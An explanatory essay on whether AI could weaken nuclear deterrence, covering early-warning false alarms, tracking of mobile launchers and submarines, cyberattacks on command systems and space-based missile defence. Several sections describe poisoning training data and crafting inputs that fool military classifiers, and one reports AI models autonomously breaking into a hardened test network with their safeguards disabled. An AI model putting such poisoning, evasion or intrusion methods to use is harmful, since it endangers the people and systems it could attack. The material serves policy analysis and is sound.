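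A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD's computer constantly sent messages to other command posts with the number of missiles it had detected, normally 000. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, so Strategic Air Command's screens showed 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Other command posts also displayed attacks, but their displays couldn't confirm the warning because all the messages came from the same computer. NORAD told them within minutes that its sensors showed nothing, yet the alert took about half an hour to end. Three days later the fault returned, and bomber crews ran to their aircraft again.

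Machine learning might have helped with the Moon echoes of 1960 and the misread sunlight of 1983, because both errors arose in handling sensor data. It is less obvious how a better missile classifier would have helped in 1978, 1979 or 1980, when the sensors had detected no attack and the error arose after the sensor stage. Software could compare each warning message with the original sensor data and flag any mismatch, but an ordinary written rule could do that without machine learning.

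The Norwegian rocket of 1995 shows a different limit, because a classifier that called it a missile-like object would have been right. It was larger than any rocket previously launched from the site, and it flew towards the North Pole on a path that took it into a Russian radar's view. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. President Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase during the incident, which Podvig doubts. Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat.

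### Learning from attacks that never happened

Missile tests and space launches give engineers real examples of rockets in flight, but no examples of hundreds of missiles arriving with decoys and perhaps explosions that disrupt the sensors. Shaw and colleagues write that warning software would therefore need synthetic data, meaning computer-generated examples. One of their interviewees urged great care in creating and checking such data because the task is so serious.

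Engineers can estimate a warning program's false-alarm rate more reliably than its detection rate. For false alarms, they can run the program on years of ordinary sensor data, since they know that no attack took place. They can measure the detection rate only on simulated attacks. A score of 99 per cent would mean that the program detects 99 per cent of the attacks its designers thought of, and a real attacker would have good reason to try something else. Russia's Sarmat missile, for example, could approach over the southern hemisphere and avoid the north-facing American radars.

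Even the false-alarm rate takes a long time to establish. A system that checked once an hour would have to run for nearly three and a half years without a false alarm before engineers could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 checks. This assumes that those years included every unusual condition the system would later meet.

An experimental US Air Force target-recognition program performed poorly when conditions changed. Its developers had trained it on angled views of one surface-to-surface missile, but testers then gave it views of several missiles from almost directly above. Fetter and Sankaran report that it was right only about 25 per cent of the time while indicating a success rate of 90 per cent. Although this was not a warning system, such misplaced confidence would be even more dangerous in a warning centre. Officers can allow for possible errors when a program's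 uncertainty estimates are accurate, but they would have little reason to question a program that wrongly indicated a high success rate.

Shaw and colleagues propose a "multi-model rule", under which several different AI models would vote on whether a warning was real. This is a sensible safeguard against a fault that only one model has. It protects much less against errors in the data that all the models receive, or gaps in the synthetic data that developers used to train them all, because five models that make the same mistakes are little better than one.

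An enemy could also cause errors on purpose, either to hide an attack or to produce so many false alarms that officers stop believing them. The false-alarm calculation doesn't apply to these errors, because it treats errors as chance events, whereas a deceiver looks for inputs that produce them every time. Voting among models may not help much, because, as Fetter and Sankaran note, inputs designed to fool one model often fool models built by other teams.

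The public can know little about how the US military would test for any of this. Its released instruction on nuclear testing covers how reliably launch orders reach crews, and Hayes (2026) finds in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* that the methods for assessing AI remain opaque.

### Would Petrov have doubted an AI?

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. A computer program reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, which the system classed as a missile attack. The alarm went automatically to the next headquarters and apparently on to the General Staff, the top of the military command.

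Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. They could also look at the picture from the satellites' sensors, which showed no launches. Petrov reported that the alarm was false. A high-level inquiry reportedly concluded that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. The satellite system had formally entered service only nine months earlier.

Podvig thinks that Petrov made the right call but that popular accounts, which often say he prevented a nuclear war, somewhat exaggerate the danger. Several more command centres were above Petrov's, and Podvig has found no evidence that any of them was preparing to treat the alarm as real. Even if Soviet leaders had believed it, they would probably have done no more than send a preliminary command, which allows a launch order to pass through the communication system. Their procedure was then to wait for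 nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch.

Russia's present rules may leave less room for error. Since 2020, its published doctrine has allowed nuclear use if there is reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision added mass launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the underlying procedure has changed little and that the wording may be meant partly to keep an attacker uncertain. But if Russian leaders launched on warning alone, a mistake like the one in 1983 would be far more dangerous.

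Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the computer. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in that tense autumn, and that a real American attack would involve more than a handful of missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had raised false alarms before. This kind of distrust was common in the Soviet forces. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed.

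A trusted AI system would have removed the last of Petrov's reasons, though the others might have survived. He could still have judged a surprise attack unlikely, but he would have had to weigh that judgement against a machine that was usually right, and experiments on automation bias suggest that people often fail to do so. The small number of missiles could have supported his doubts if the developers had trained the software mainly on simulated mass attacks, since five missiles would have been unlike its training data. If they had included small attacks, the software might have reported one with high confidence.

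Distrust of alarms is also dangerous, because officers who have dismissed dozens of false ones may dismiss a real one. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained after the 1979 alarm that false alerts were not rare and that he was disturbed by the "complacency" about handling them. Better software would make false alarms rarer, but it would also make each remaining one more convincing. In the worked example, the improved filter raised the chance that a single alarm was real from 9 per cent to 50 per cent. An officer who had watched the system perform faultlessly for years could easily treat that 50 per cent chance as a certainty.

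Much would depend on what information the officer could see. Petrov's crew compared the computer's assessment with the satellite picture and found that they did not match. A system that merged both into a single score would have hidden the mismatch, however good its software was.

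## Finding and targeting mobile missile launchers

Software that finds mobile missile launchers is more dangerous than better early warning, which can make one nuclear-armed state safer without threatening another. The software is dangerous because Russia and China count on those launchers surviving a first strike. But finding and targeting them would take much more than a program that recognises launchers in photographs, and AI would help with only part of the work.

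### From detection to strike

An attacker has to detect a vehicle, identify it as a launcher, keep track of it and hit it before it moves away. The US Air Force divides this work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. According to Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the Air Force wants AI mainly to shorten the time between detecting a target and releasing a weapon.

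Machine learning helps most with detection and identification. Satellites collect far more images than analysts can examine, but a classifier can scan all of them and flag the few that may contain a launcher.

Tracking a launcher means establishing that a vehicle in one image is the same one as in an earlier image. Software can match the vehicle across images, predict which road it will take and choose where to point a satellite next, but it cannot detect a launcher that no sensor covers.

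AI adds least to the strike itself, because it can match weapons to targets quickly but cannot shorten a missile's flight time. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that long-range ballistic missiles fly for 20 to 40 minutes, depending on range and trajectory. Cruise missiles would take hours to reach nuclear targets inside Russia or China.

The United States tried to automate this work before modern machine learning. In the late 1980s, a research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment sought to use AI to target the Soviet Union's mobile launchers. According to Geist and Lohn, expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists, would turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans for B-2 bomber crews to carry out. The project was part of a larger set of planned systems that would have severely threatened the Soviet arsenal, but the AI of the time was not good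 enough for such tasks.

### How far a launcher can get

If a satellite detects a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour and then loses it for ten minutes, the launcher could be anywhere within nearly 7 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 140 square kilometres. After an hour, the area would be about 5,000 square kilometres. Because the area grows with the square of the time, even short gaps in coverage matter.

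Roads narrow the search because a loaded launcher is very heavy. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li, an arms-control specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calculated how many American warheads it would take to destroy a Chinese DF-31 launcher. Li estimated that the missile and launcher together weigh about 56 tonnes, just within the limit for standard Chinese roads. China then had an average of 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre of territory, so the ten-minute circle contains only about 24 kilometres of road.

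Li's method is to work out how much road the launcher could reach before the warheads arrive, and divide it by the length of road that one warhead covers:

*warheads needed = road density × π × (distance the launcher could travel)² ÷ (2 × lethal radius)*

For a 100-kiloton warhead, Li used a lethal radius of 2.875 kilometres, so each warhead would cover 5.75 kilometres of road. He assumed the missile came from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away and took 14 minutes to arrive. Destroying a launcher moving at 20 kilometres an hour would take two warheads, and destroying one moving at 40 kilometres an hour would take eight. On a very dense road network, the attacker would have to cover the whole circle the launcher could have reached, which would double both numbers.

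These figures assume the attacker knows exactly where the launcher is at the moment of firing. The table extends Li's formula to cases where the last sighting is older. It keeps his road density and flight time and assumes the launcher moves at 40 kilometres an hour.

| Age of the last sighting at firing | Distance the launcher could travel before impact | Area it could be in | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|---|
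| 0 minutes | 9 km | 270 sq km | 8 |
| 10 minutes | 16 km | 800 sq km | 24 |
| 1 hour | 49 km | 7,600 sq km | 226 |

An attacker who knew how a launcher usually moved could target it with fewer weapons. Cold War plans for attacking Soviet launchers combined bombardment with intelligence about their movement patterns. Machine learning is good at finding such patterns, provided the crews keep to them.

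Geist and Lohn used a RAND model that accounts for limits on sensing and image processing, the speed of the attacking weapons and the radius within which each one destroys a launcher. With a flight time of ten minutes, it would take three 475-kiloton or five 100-kiloton submarine-launched warheads to cover one launcher. This is roughly consistent with Li's formula for dense roads, which also gives five 100-kiloton warheads for a ten-minute flight if the launcher moves at about 30 kilometres an hour.

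Fetter and Sankaran give higher numbers. They estimate that attacking a launcher would take several to a dozen warheads if it were confined to a single road, and at least several dozen if it could use many roads or leave them after a warning. The estimates differ mainly because they assume different speeds, roads and flight times, which better image recognition would not change.

The number of launchers matters too. Li assumed that China would have about 20 DF-31s and concluded that the United States could destroy them all if it knew where they were, and that movement alone would not save them. China now has about 132 mobile ICBM launchers. At 8 to 16 warheads each, attacking all of them would take about 1,050 to 2,100 warheads. For comparison, the now-expired New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each.

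Firing from closer range would reduce the number of weapons needed much more than better software would. In the RAND model, one or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles launched from near the target would be enough. If the flight took only a few minutes, even conventional weapons might work. Geist and Lohn consider the conventional option especially destabilising, because a threat to use conventional weapons is far more believable than a threat to use nuclear ones. But the attacker would have to move its forces very close to the launchers, and its chance to strike might last only minutes. The arrival of those forces could persuade the other side to fire first. Geist and Lohn therefore suggest verifiable agreements to keep such weapons a certain distance away.

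Another solution would be to send a missile new target coordinates during its flight. Fetter and Sankaran explain that the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them, because an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. Ballistic missile warheads also cannot manoeuvre after they separate from the missile, about ten minutes after launch. The United States could build missiles without these limits, but it would need many of them.

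### Watching without a break

Satellites that take ordinary photographs need daylight and fairly clear skies, and over land they have both only about 30 per cent of the time. In 2024, the American company Planet had 21 SkySat satellites that could photograph a given place about six times a day, and it planned to raise this to 30 times a day. Thirty evenly spaced images a day would still leave gaps of 48 minutes, in which a launcher could travel 32 kilometres.

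Radar works at night and through cloud. A satellite can use synthetic aperture radar to combine echoes collected along its path into a detailed image of the ground. It can also use moving-target radar to pick out vehicles, because motion towards or away from the satellite slightly changes the frequency of the echo.

The Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites in 2007. Fetter and Sankaran report that the system would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and about the same amount to run for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that share to 75 per cent would have required 88 satellites, with each additional one costing roughly $1 billion.

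In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MacDonald modelled how an attacker could find and target mobile launchers. He designed sets of satellites and ran repeated random simulations of how often they would detect launchers. He then modelled how uncertain the attacker would be about each launcher's position and how many weapons it would need to cover the possible locations. He found that tracking launchers well enough to attack them would take 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars. Cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat the system.

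Small satellites have since reduced the price of surveying a given area with radar by half at most, before counting launches and operations. Fetter and Sankaran describe 18 satellites launched by the Finnish company ICEYE that each weigh 85 kilograms, cost $5 million to $10 million and can distinguish details as small as 25 centimetres. Each can survey only about a hundredth of the area that one of the large satellites in the 2007 study would have covered, so matching one large satellite would take about a hundred small ones, which would cost $500 million to $1 billion. The main advantage of small satellites is that they can be spread out, which shortens the gaps between passes. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could provide persistent coverage.

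Satellites that cover an area might still fail to track a launcher in it. Li examined how a DF-31 crew could evade a planned American system of 21 radar satellites. Each satellite would watch a given place for about 13 minutes before the next took over, and the crew could exploit its blind spots.

- **Shelter.** A launcher driving three metres from a row of three-storey buildings would be hidden from any satellite lower than 51 degrees above the horizon on that side. The radar also could not detect targets almost directly below it. That left less than a one-in-four chance of detection. A road lined with trees would hide the launcher almost completely.
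- **Direction.** Moving-target radar misses a vehicle that is travelling across its line of sight. This could hide a slow launcher for 36 to 100 seconds on a straight road. If it turned at a busy junction, the radar might detect several vehicles afterwards without any way to tell which one was the launcher.
- **Shape.** A cover with flat, slightly tilted sides would reflect most of the radar signal away from the satellite. If it made the launcher's radar signature five times smaller, the United States would need 50 satellites instead of 21. At the theoretical limit, a signature a thousand times smaller, it would need more than 2,100.

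Li concluded that neither country could be confident of an advantage. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, was more optimistic about the launchers' chances of survival. He argued that other scholars had underestimated those chances by implicitly assuming that crews would operate the launchers badly. In his analysis, simple changes in how crews operate would protect the launchers today, even against several kinds of remote sensing combined.

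Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, takes the opposite view. He agrees that no single technology will deliver a breakthrough, but expects great improvements from combining satellites and drones with tracked mobile phones, security cameras, hacked computers and human informants. AI would direct these sources and identify targets from the information they collected. He argues that American defence institutions have repeatedly underestimated how fast such technology advances.

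Bracken's argument is a serious challenge to calculations based on radar, because trees can hide a launcher from a satellite but not from an informant at its base or from software that tracks a driver's phone. But an informant at one base can't help find the launchers at another, and Bracken doesn't show that these sources would cover every launcher at the same moment, as an attacker would need.

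The attacker might also avoid the tracking problem by striking before the launchers leave their bases. According to Bracken, no country has ever sent out its whole mobile force. Fetter and Sankaran warn that satellites able to detect preparations for dispersal could tempt an attacker to strike first if it already believed war was coming. Li advised avoiding this by moving a few missiles at a time in peacetime, in cloudy weather, and hiding them at new sites.

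The side hiding its launchers could also attack the satellites searching for them. Participants in Geist and Lohn's workshop suggested stopping an AI-assisted search by attacking the sensors and communications links instead of the AI. Burdette (2025) says the conventional wisdom is that the attacker has an overwhelming advantage when satellites are the target. Large constellations of small satellites would make it harder for the attacker to succeed, since it would have to destroy many satellites faster than their owner could replace them.

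### Launchers among lorries

Even with perfect coverage, software would have to distinguish a few launchers from a huge number of other vehicles. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that a program that mistook only 0.01 per cent of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher.

If the attacker needed eight warheads for each target, the false targets would make the attack impossible. But if other intelligence narrowed the search to an area with 10,000 vehicles for each launcher, the same program would produce only about one false target for every real one. This is the best argument for Bracken's combination of sources, because each source leaves fewer vehicles to sort using the others.

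The estimate also assumes that the program's error rate stays the same in use. In the Air Force experiment, the error rate changed greatly when the viewing angle changed, and the program was right only about 25 per cent of the time. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) attributes the figures to Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer. Simpson was less worried by the low accuracy than by the program's 90 per cent confidence, and called it "confidently wrong". A planner with 100 such identifications would expect about 10 to be wrong, but about 75 would be.

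Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. This kind of failure, which engineers call brittleness, occurs when the training images come mostly from one type of sensor or one viewpoint, so the program learns features that don't appear in images from others. A driverless-car company can fix this by collecting more pictures of pedestrians, but an air force cannot easily collect more pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles, so its engineers increasingly rely on synthetic data.

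Image recognition has improved greatly since 2021, so the 25 per cent figure is a poor guide to current software. The gap between measured confidence and real accuracy is a more lasting problem, because American engineers can test a program only on launchers they have photographed, not on any that China has kept hidden for a war.

### How to mislead a model

The side that owns the launchers can also cause errors deliberately, most simply with decoys, which make the attacker waste weapons. If each real launcher had ten convincing copies and each target required eight warheads, the attacker would have to fire 88 warheads to be sure of covering each real launcher.

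A state can also disguise real launchers as ordinary vehicles. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a mobile ICBM in a vehicle that looked the same from outside as a common articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran write that even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads. A better classifier would not have helped, because the images did not contain the information needed to tell the vehicles apart.

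Altered inputs can fool a classifier because its score depends on thousands of pixels. Someone with a copy of the program can calculate which small changes would lower the score for "launcher". Each change may be too slight for a person to notice, but together they can push the score below the detection threshold. Researchers have also done this with physical objects, for example by altering stop signs to fool automated cars.

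A country can look for ways to fool a launcher-recognition program without having a copy of it. Fetter and Sankaran describe how researchers trained a substitute that did the same task, found inputs that fooled it, and then used them against the original. China could do this with its own launcher classifier. This would be harder than altering a digital image, because China would have to alter the launcher itself in a way that worked from many angles and perhaps against radar as well as cameras. China also could not see the American results to check whether the alteration had worked.

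Tainted training data causes errors earlier, while the model is still learning. Geist and Lohn list several ways to taint the data. An insider or a hacker could replace some of the images, or an enemy could plant misleading examples in public data. A state could also behave misleadingly for years. If it always moved its launchers with the same escort vehicles in peacetime, a model trained on those images might learn to look for the escort, which the state could leave behind in a war. Because real images of launchers are scarce, even a few bad examples could have a large effect.

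Engineers have tried to defend models against such tricks, with mixed results. In 2020, researchers defeated 13 recently proposed defences. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that neither side can be sure of success, because no attack or defence works in every case.

This uncertainty should worry the attacker more, because it has to be right the first time. In the 1991 Gulf War, American Patriot missile defences failed because the incoming missiles broke up in flight and accidentally produced debris that confused the tracking software. Engineers had to change the software 11 times before the system worked, but a country carrying out a nuclear first strike would have no time to make any changes. It might also face deceptions that its enemy had never used in peacetime.

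Participants in Geist and Lohn's workshops disagreed about whether AI would expose mobile launchers to attack. One group, mostly nuclear-security specialists, concluded that AI could make it possible to track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on models that generate realistic fake data, thought that states would be able to exploit the weaknesses of machine learning to keep their launchers hidden.

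Edward Geist argued in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI may favour deception over detection. For example, Fetter and Sankaran expect generative AI to make it possible to produce large numbers of false radio transmissions that are hard to tell from real ones. They think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each genuine one. The searching state would then need AI just to regain its earlier ability to find launchers.

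Deception may not reassure the side using it. A government that hides its launchers well may not know it has succeeded, and if its leaders believe an adversary can track the launchers, they could be almost as frightened as if it really could.

### Why nearly all is not enough

If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, five would survive on average. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of destroying all 100 would be 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent.

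| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even 95 per cent is a demanding standard, because the attacker has to detect, identify, track and hit each launcher. If each step worked 95 per cent of the time, the attacker would destroy only about 81 of every 100 launchers, and 19 would survive. Perfect identification would still leave about 14.

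The outcomes would probably not be independent. The same trick might hide every launcher, or a stolen dispersal plan might reveal them all. In an extreme case, the attack might have a 95 per cent chance of destroying every launcher and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors would still be five, but the attacker would be far more likely to escape retaliation altogether. It would also risk retaliation by the entire force, and it could never test the 95 per cent estimate it was relying on.

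The 2026 war with Iran suggests that mobile launchers are hard to find and destroy, although the missiles were conventional. American forces used the Maven Smart System in the campaign, and Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. Yet roughly half of Iran's launchers were still intact after five weeks of daily strikes, according to US intelligence assessments reported by Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. Ynetnews' *Iran still has half its missile launchers despite weeks of strikes* gives a lower Israeli estimate of about a quarter still operational, but this excludes launchers buried underground.

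The search for Iran's mobile launchers is an imperfect test of AI. Public accounts do not show how much it relied on Maven, and some launchers had probably been found but survived because bombs could not reach them. A nuclear attacker would have far more powerful weapons. But the United States and Israel had weeks to search and strike repeatedly in a country much smaller than Russia or China, whereas a nuclear first strike would have to succeed within minutes.

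Counting Iran's remaining missiles also proved difficult. In November 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* reported that American officials estimated that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 left, but found the exact number hard to track. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, said that such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information". A government planning a first strike would need an exact count of launchers, because it could not target one it did not know about.

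## Submarines, command networks and missile defence: whether AI could remove the ability to retaliate

An attacker that destroyed every mobile launcher in Russia or China would still have to deal with submarines at sea and any missiles that left their silos before its own weapons arrived. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed the attacker's options in a March 2026 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours. It could destroy the weapons, stop the order to fire from reaching them, or shoot down the missiles after launch. It would not have to do all three perfectly, since good missile defences could make up for a few missed weapons, but one method would have to stop whatever another missed.

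### Listening for submarines

Radio waves, including radar, hardly penetrate seawater, so navies search for submerged submarines mainly by listening for them. Sound that spreads evenly in all directions loses three-quarters of its intensity each time the distance doubles, and the noise of a quiet submarine soon fades into the noise of waves and shipping.

Deep water can carry sound much further. Sound travels fast in the warm water near the surface, slows in the colder water below, and speeds up again at greater depths because of the pressure. Sound waves bend towards the layer where they travel most slowly, called the "deep sound channel", so they stay trapped in it and can travel for hundreds of miles.

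During the Cold War, the US Navy listened for Soviet submarines with a network of underwater microphones called SOSUS. Geography also helped, according to *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015), because early Soviet submarines carried short-range missiles and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get close enough to the United States. SOSUS showed roughly where a submarine was, and the navy then sent aircraft or a quiet attack submarine to find it. The attack submarine sometimes followed its target for an entire patrol. At least three times in 1970, an American submarine collided with the one it was trailing.

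The Soviet Union reduced this advantage in the 1970s by introducing submarines whose missiles could reach the United States from near Soviet ports. Those waters were too shallow for the deep sound channel, and the Soviet navy could protect the submarines there. The Americans responded with ships that towed long sonar arrays and with sensors they could lay quickly near the Soviet patrol areas. They also reportedly tapped undersea naval cables, which revealed the timing and tactics of patrols. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the US Navy could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were.

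Long and Green conclude that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts believed. They take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked. Much of their evidence comes from American officers and officials, whose confidence was never tested in war. Still, their history is a good reason not to assume submarines will always be safe.

AI could help a navy hear submarines by picking out their faint noise from the background. Suppose new software could recognise a signal four times fainter than before. If the sound spread evenly in all directions, the detection range would double and each sensor would cover four times the area. But an adversary could cancel the gain by making its submarines four times quieter.

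The table shows how many underwater drones it would take to keep a whole sea within detection range, ignoring overlaps in their coverage. The ranges are illustrative, since real ones are secret and vary with conditions.

| Detection range | Drones for 1 million sq km | Drones for 26 million sq km |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 13,000 | 330,000 |
| 10 km | 3,200 | 83,000 |
| 50 km | 130 | 3,300 |

The larger area is 10 million square miles, but Winter-Levy puts the search area for American submarines at tens of millions. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay closer to home, so the first column may fit them better. A few thousand drones might be affordable, but they would have to work in waters where Russia or China could find and sabotage them. Most underwater drones also can't operate for long and can communicate covertly only over short distances.

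Other sensors might narrow the search. Winter-Levy mentions detectors that pick up the disturbance a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, proposes a large constellation of radar satellites in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). In some conditions, such satellites can detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites with lasers might detect even stationary submarines at depths of up to 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Pimpale accepts that both methods would give only temporary sightings and that drones would have to track the submarines continuously.

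A brief sighting is more useful against a submarine than against a launcher on a road. At 5 knots, or about 9 kilometres an hour, a submarine travels only 1.5 kilometres in ten minutes, so a prompt nuclear attack on a fresh sighting could well succeed. But after a day without contact, the submarine could be anywhere in an area of about 155,000 square kilometres.

An attacker that struck without warning would also have fewer submarines to find. Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, points out that most states keep only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea in peacetime and the rest in port, where they are easy targets. The attacker might therefore have to track only a handful, but it would have to track all of them at once, because even one submarine can, according to Winter-Levy, carry as many as 200 warheads.

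The submarines' owner could also interfere with the search, for example by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who considered many such moves and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. This seems more likely than not, because each sensor would cover little water and a search would need many of them. The forecast is less certain for a small fleet that leaves from one or two known ports, because an enemy could try to follow each submarine from the start of its patrol.

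### Cutting off the order to fire

An attacker that could not find all the weapons might try to disable the command system that controls them. Better software would make little difference to some parts of that system, such as the bunkers Lalwani describes, which are 700 metres underground and could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI might make it easier to find mobile command posts, but Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way it could threaten the command system. Intruders might disable early-warning systems or interrupt orders, and even a short delay would give the attacker more time to destroy weapons.

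Long and Green cite an account that by the 1980s American eavesdroppers had discovered a flaw in Soviet communications that would have let the United States prevent the high command from sending orders to its missile forces, submarines and aircraft. The Soviet Union apparently fixed the flaw later. If the account is right, even a superpower's nuclear command could have a disastrous weakness, but an attacker could not count on it lasting.

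Isolation and old hardware make a remote attack harder. An intruder cannot use the internet to reach a computer that has no connection to outside networks, and cannot install malware on an analogue radio that runs no software. The attacker would need something like an insider or a tampered spare part. Winter-Levy also expects nuclear states to run several networks with different software and radio frequencies, so that no single flaw would disable them all. The United States is losing some of the protection of old hardware as the Pentagon converts analogue parts of its nuclear command system to digital.

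AI is rapidly getting better at breaking into computer networks. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Only that April, the institute had reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network.

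According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the models started the test on a computer connected to the network but had no login details for it. They had to obtain a scrambled copy of an administrator's password, which would give them control of the company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models designed experiments to investigate the defences and built some of their own tools.

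This result does not show that the same models could break into a nuclear command system. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' security features, and no people or AI systems were responding to the intrusion. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Most importantly, the models started with a connection to the network, which isolation would deny them. However, the simulation did not rely on cloud services, so in that respect it may resemble an old military system more than it resembles most companies' networks.

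The goal was also far easier than preventing retaliation, because the models needed one password and could take all day to get it, while an attacker would have to disable many different systems within the same few minutes. Winter-Levy adds that the attacker could not safely test its malware on the real networks, because discovery might look like the start of a first strike. It could practise on a copy, but the copy would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a highly secret system.

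Pimpale is much more worried about first strikes, but he too thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright. He expects flaws found by AI to confuse or delay such a system, or to make leaders less confident in it.

Even a complete loss of communications might not prevent retaliation. Lalwani notes that British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after judging that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to fire.

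### Shooting down the missiles that survive

Missile defence could help an attacker even if it couldn't stop Russia's whole arsenal, because it would face only the missiles that survived the first strike. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors, each with about a 55 per cent chance of success, according to Pimpale's longer essay. If it fired four at each missile and the misses were independent, it could engage 11 missiles and would have about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all. In practice, the missiles might release decoys, which usually cost much less than interceptors.

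AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but it would need good training data. Winter-Levy points out that adversaries could corrupt this data by releasing misleading objects during missile tests they expect the United States to watch.

Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would avoid this problem by attacking missiles earlier. The order called for space-based interceptors, satellites that would ram a missile while its motors were still burning. At that stage, the missile is bright and has not yet released its warheads or decoys.

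In September 2026, Stein, Lewis and Lair, in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimated how many interceptors this would take. Their study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, adapts a model from 1990. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth constantly, so only a few are within reach of a given missile base at any moment. In simplified form, the calculation is:

*interceptors needed = missiles launched together × (area the satellites pass over ÷ area within one interceptor's reach)*

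An interceptor's range is limited to the distance it can fly before the missile's motors burn out. The defender uses part of the burn time to detect the launch, confirm that it is a threat and fire, a period Stein and colleagues call the release time. If a missile burns for 190 seconds and the release time is 30 seconds, an interceptor flying at 4 kilometres a second can travel 640 kilometres.

China's densest silo field, at Hami, has 110 silos within a radius of 25 kilometres. Under these assumptions, only about one interceptor in 250 would be within reach of the field, so having one available for each missile would require about 27,000 interceptors. The table applies the formula to other combinations that Stein and colleagues consider.

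| Missile burn time | Release time | Interceptor speed | Interceptors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 seconds | 45 seconds | 4 km/s | 33,000 |
| 190 seconds | 30 seconds | 4 km/s | 27,000 |
| 190 seconds | 15 seconds | 4 km/s | 23,000 |
| 190 seconds | 30 seconds | 6 km/s | 12,000 |
| 100 seconds | 30 seconds | 4 km/s | 130,000 |

For comparison, SpaceX's Starlink, the largest existing satellite constellation, has about 10,500 satellites. The interceptor estimates include no spares, and aiming two interceptors at each missile would double them. Even against four North Korean missiles with a 100-second burn time, Stein and colleagues found that the United States would need more than 5,000 interceptors. They consider 4 kilometres a second the most feasible interceptor speed, because faster interceptors need much heavier boosters.

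AI could help most directly by shortening the release time. Cutting it from 45 seconds to 15 would reduce the number of interceptors needed against missiles launched from Hami by about 10,000. But it would leave people almost no time to decide whether to fire, and the system might attack a peaceful space launch. China could also offset the reduction many times over by building missiles that burn for only 100 seconds. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that such a missile would be only 5 per cent heavier.

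Stein and colleagues put the initial cost at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, depending on the threat. Their estimate assumes that each interceptor costs $1.3 million, which they consider unrealistically cheap. About a fifth of the satellites would then need replacing each year because they would fall out of orbit or fail. Russia or China could also destroy the satellites, blind their sensors with lasers or launch cheap unarmed missiles to use up the interceptors.

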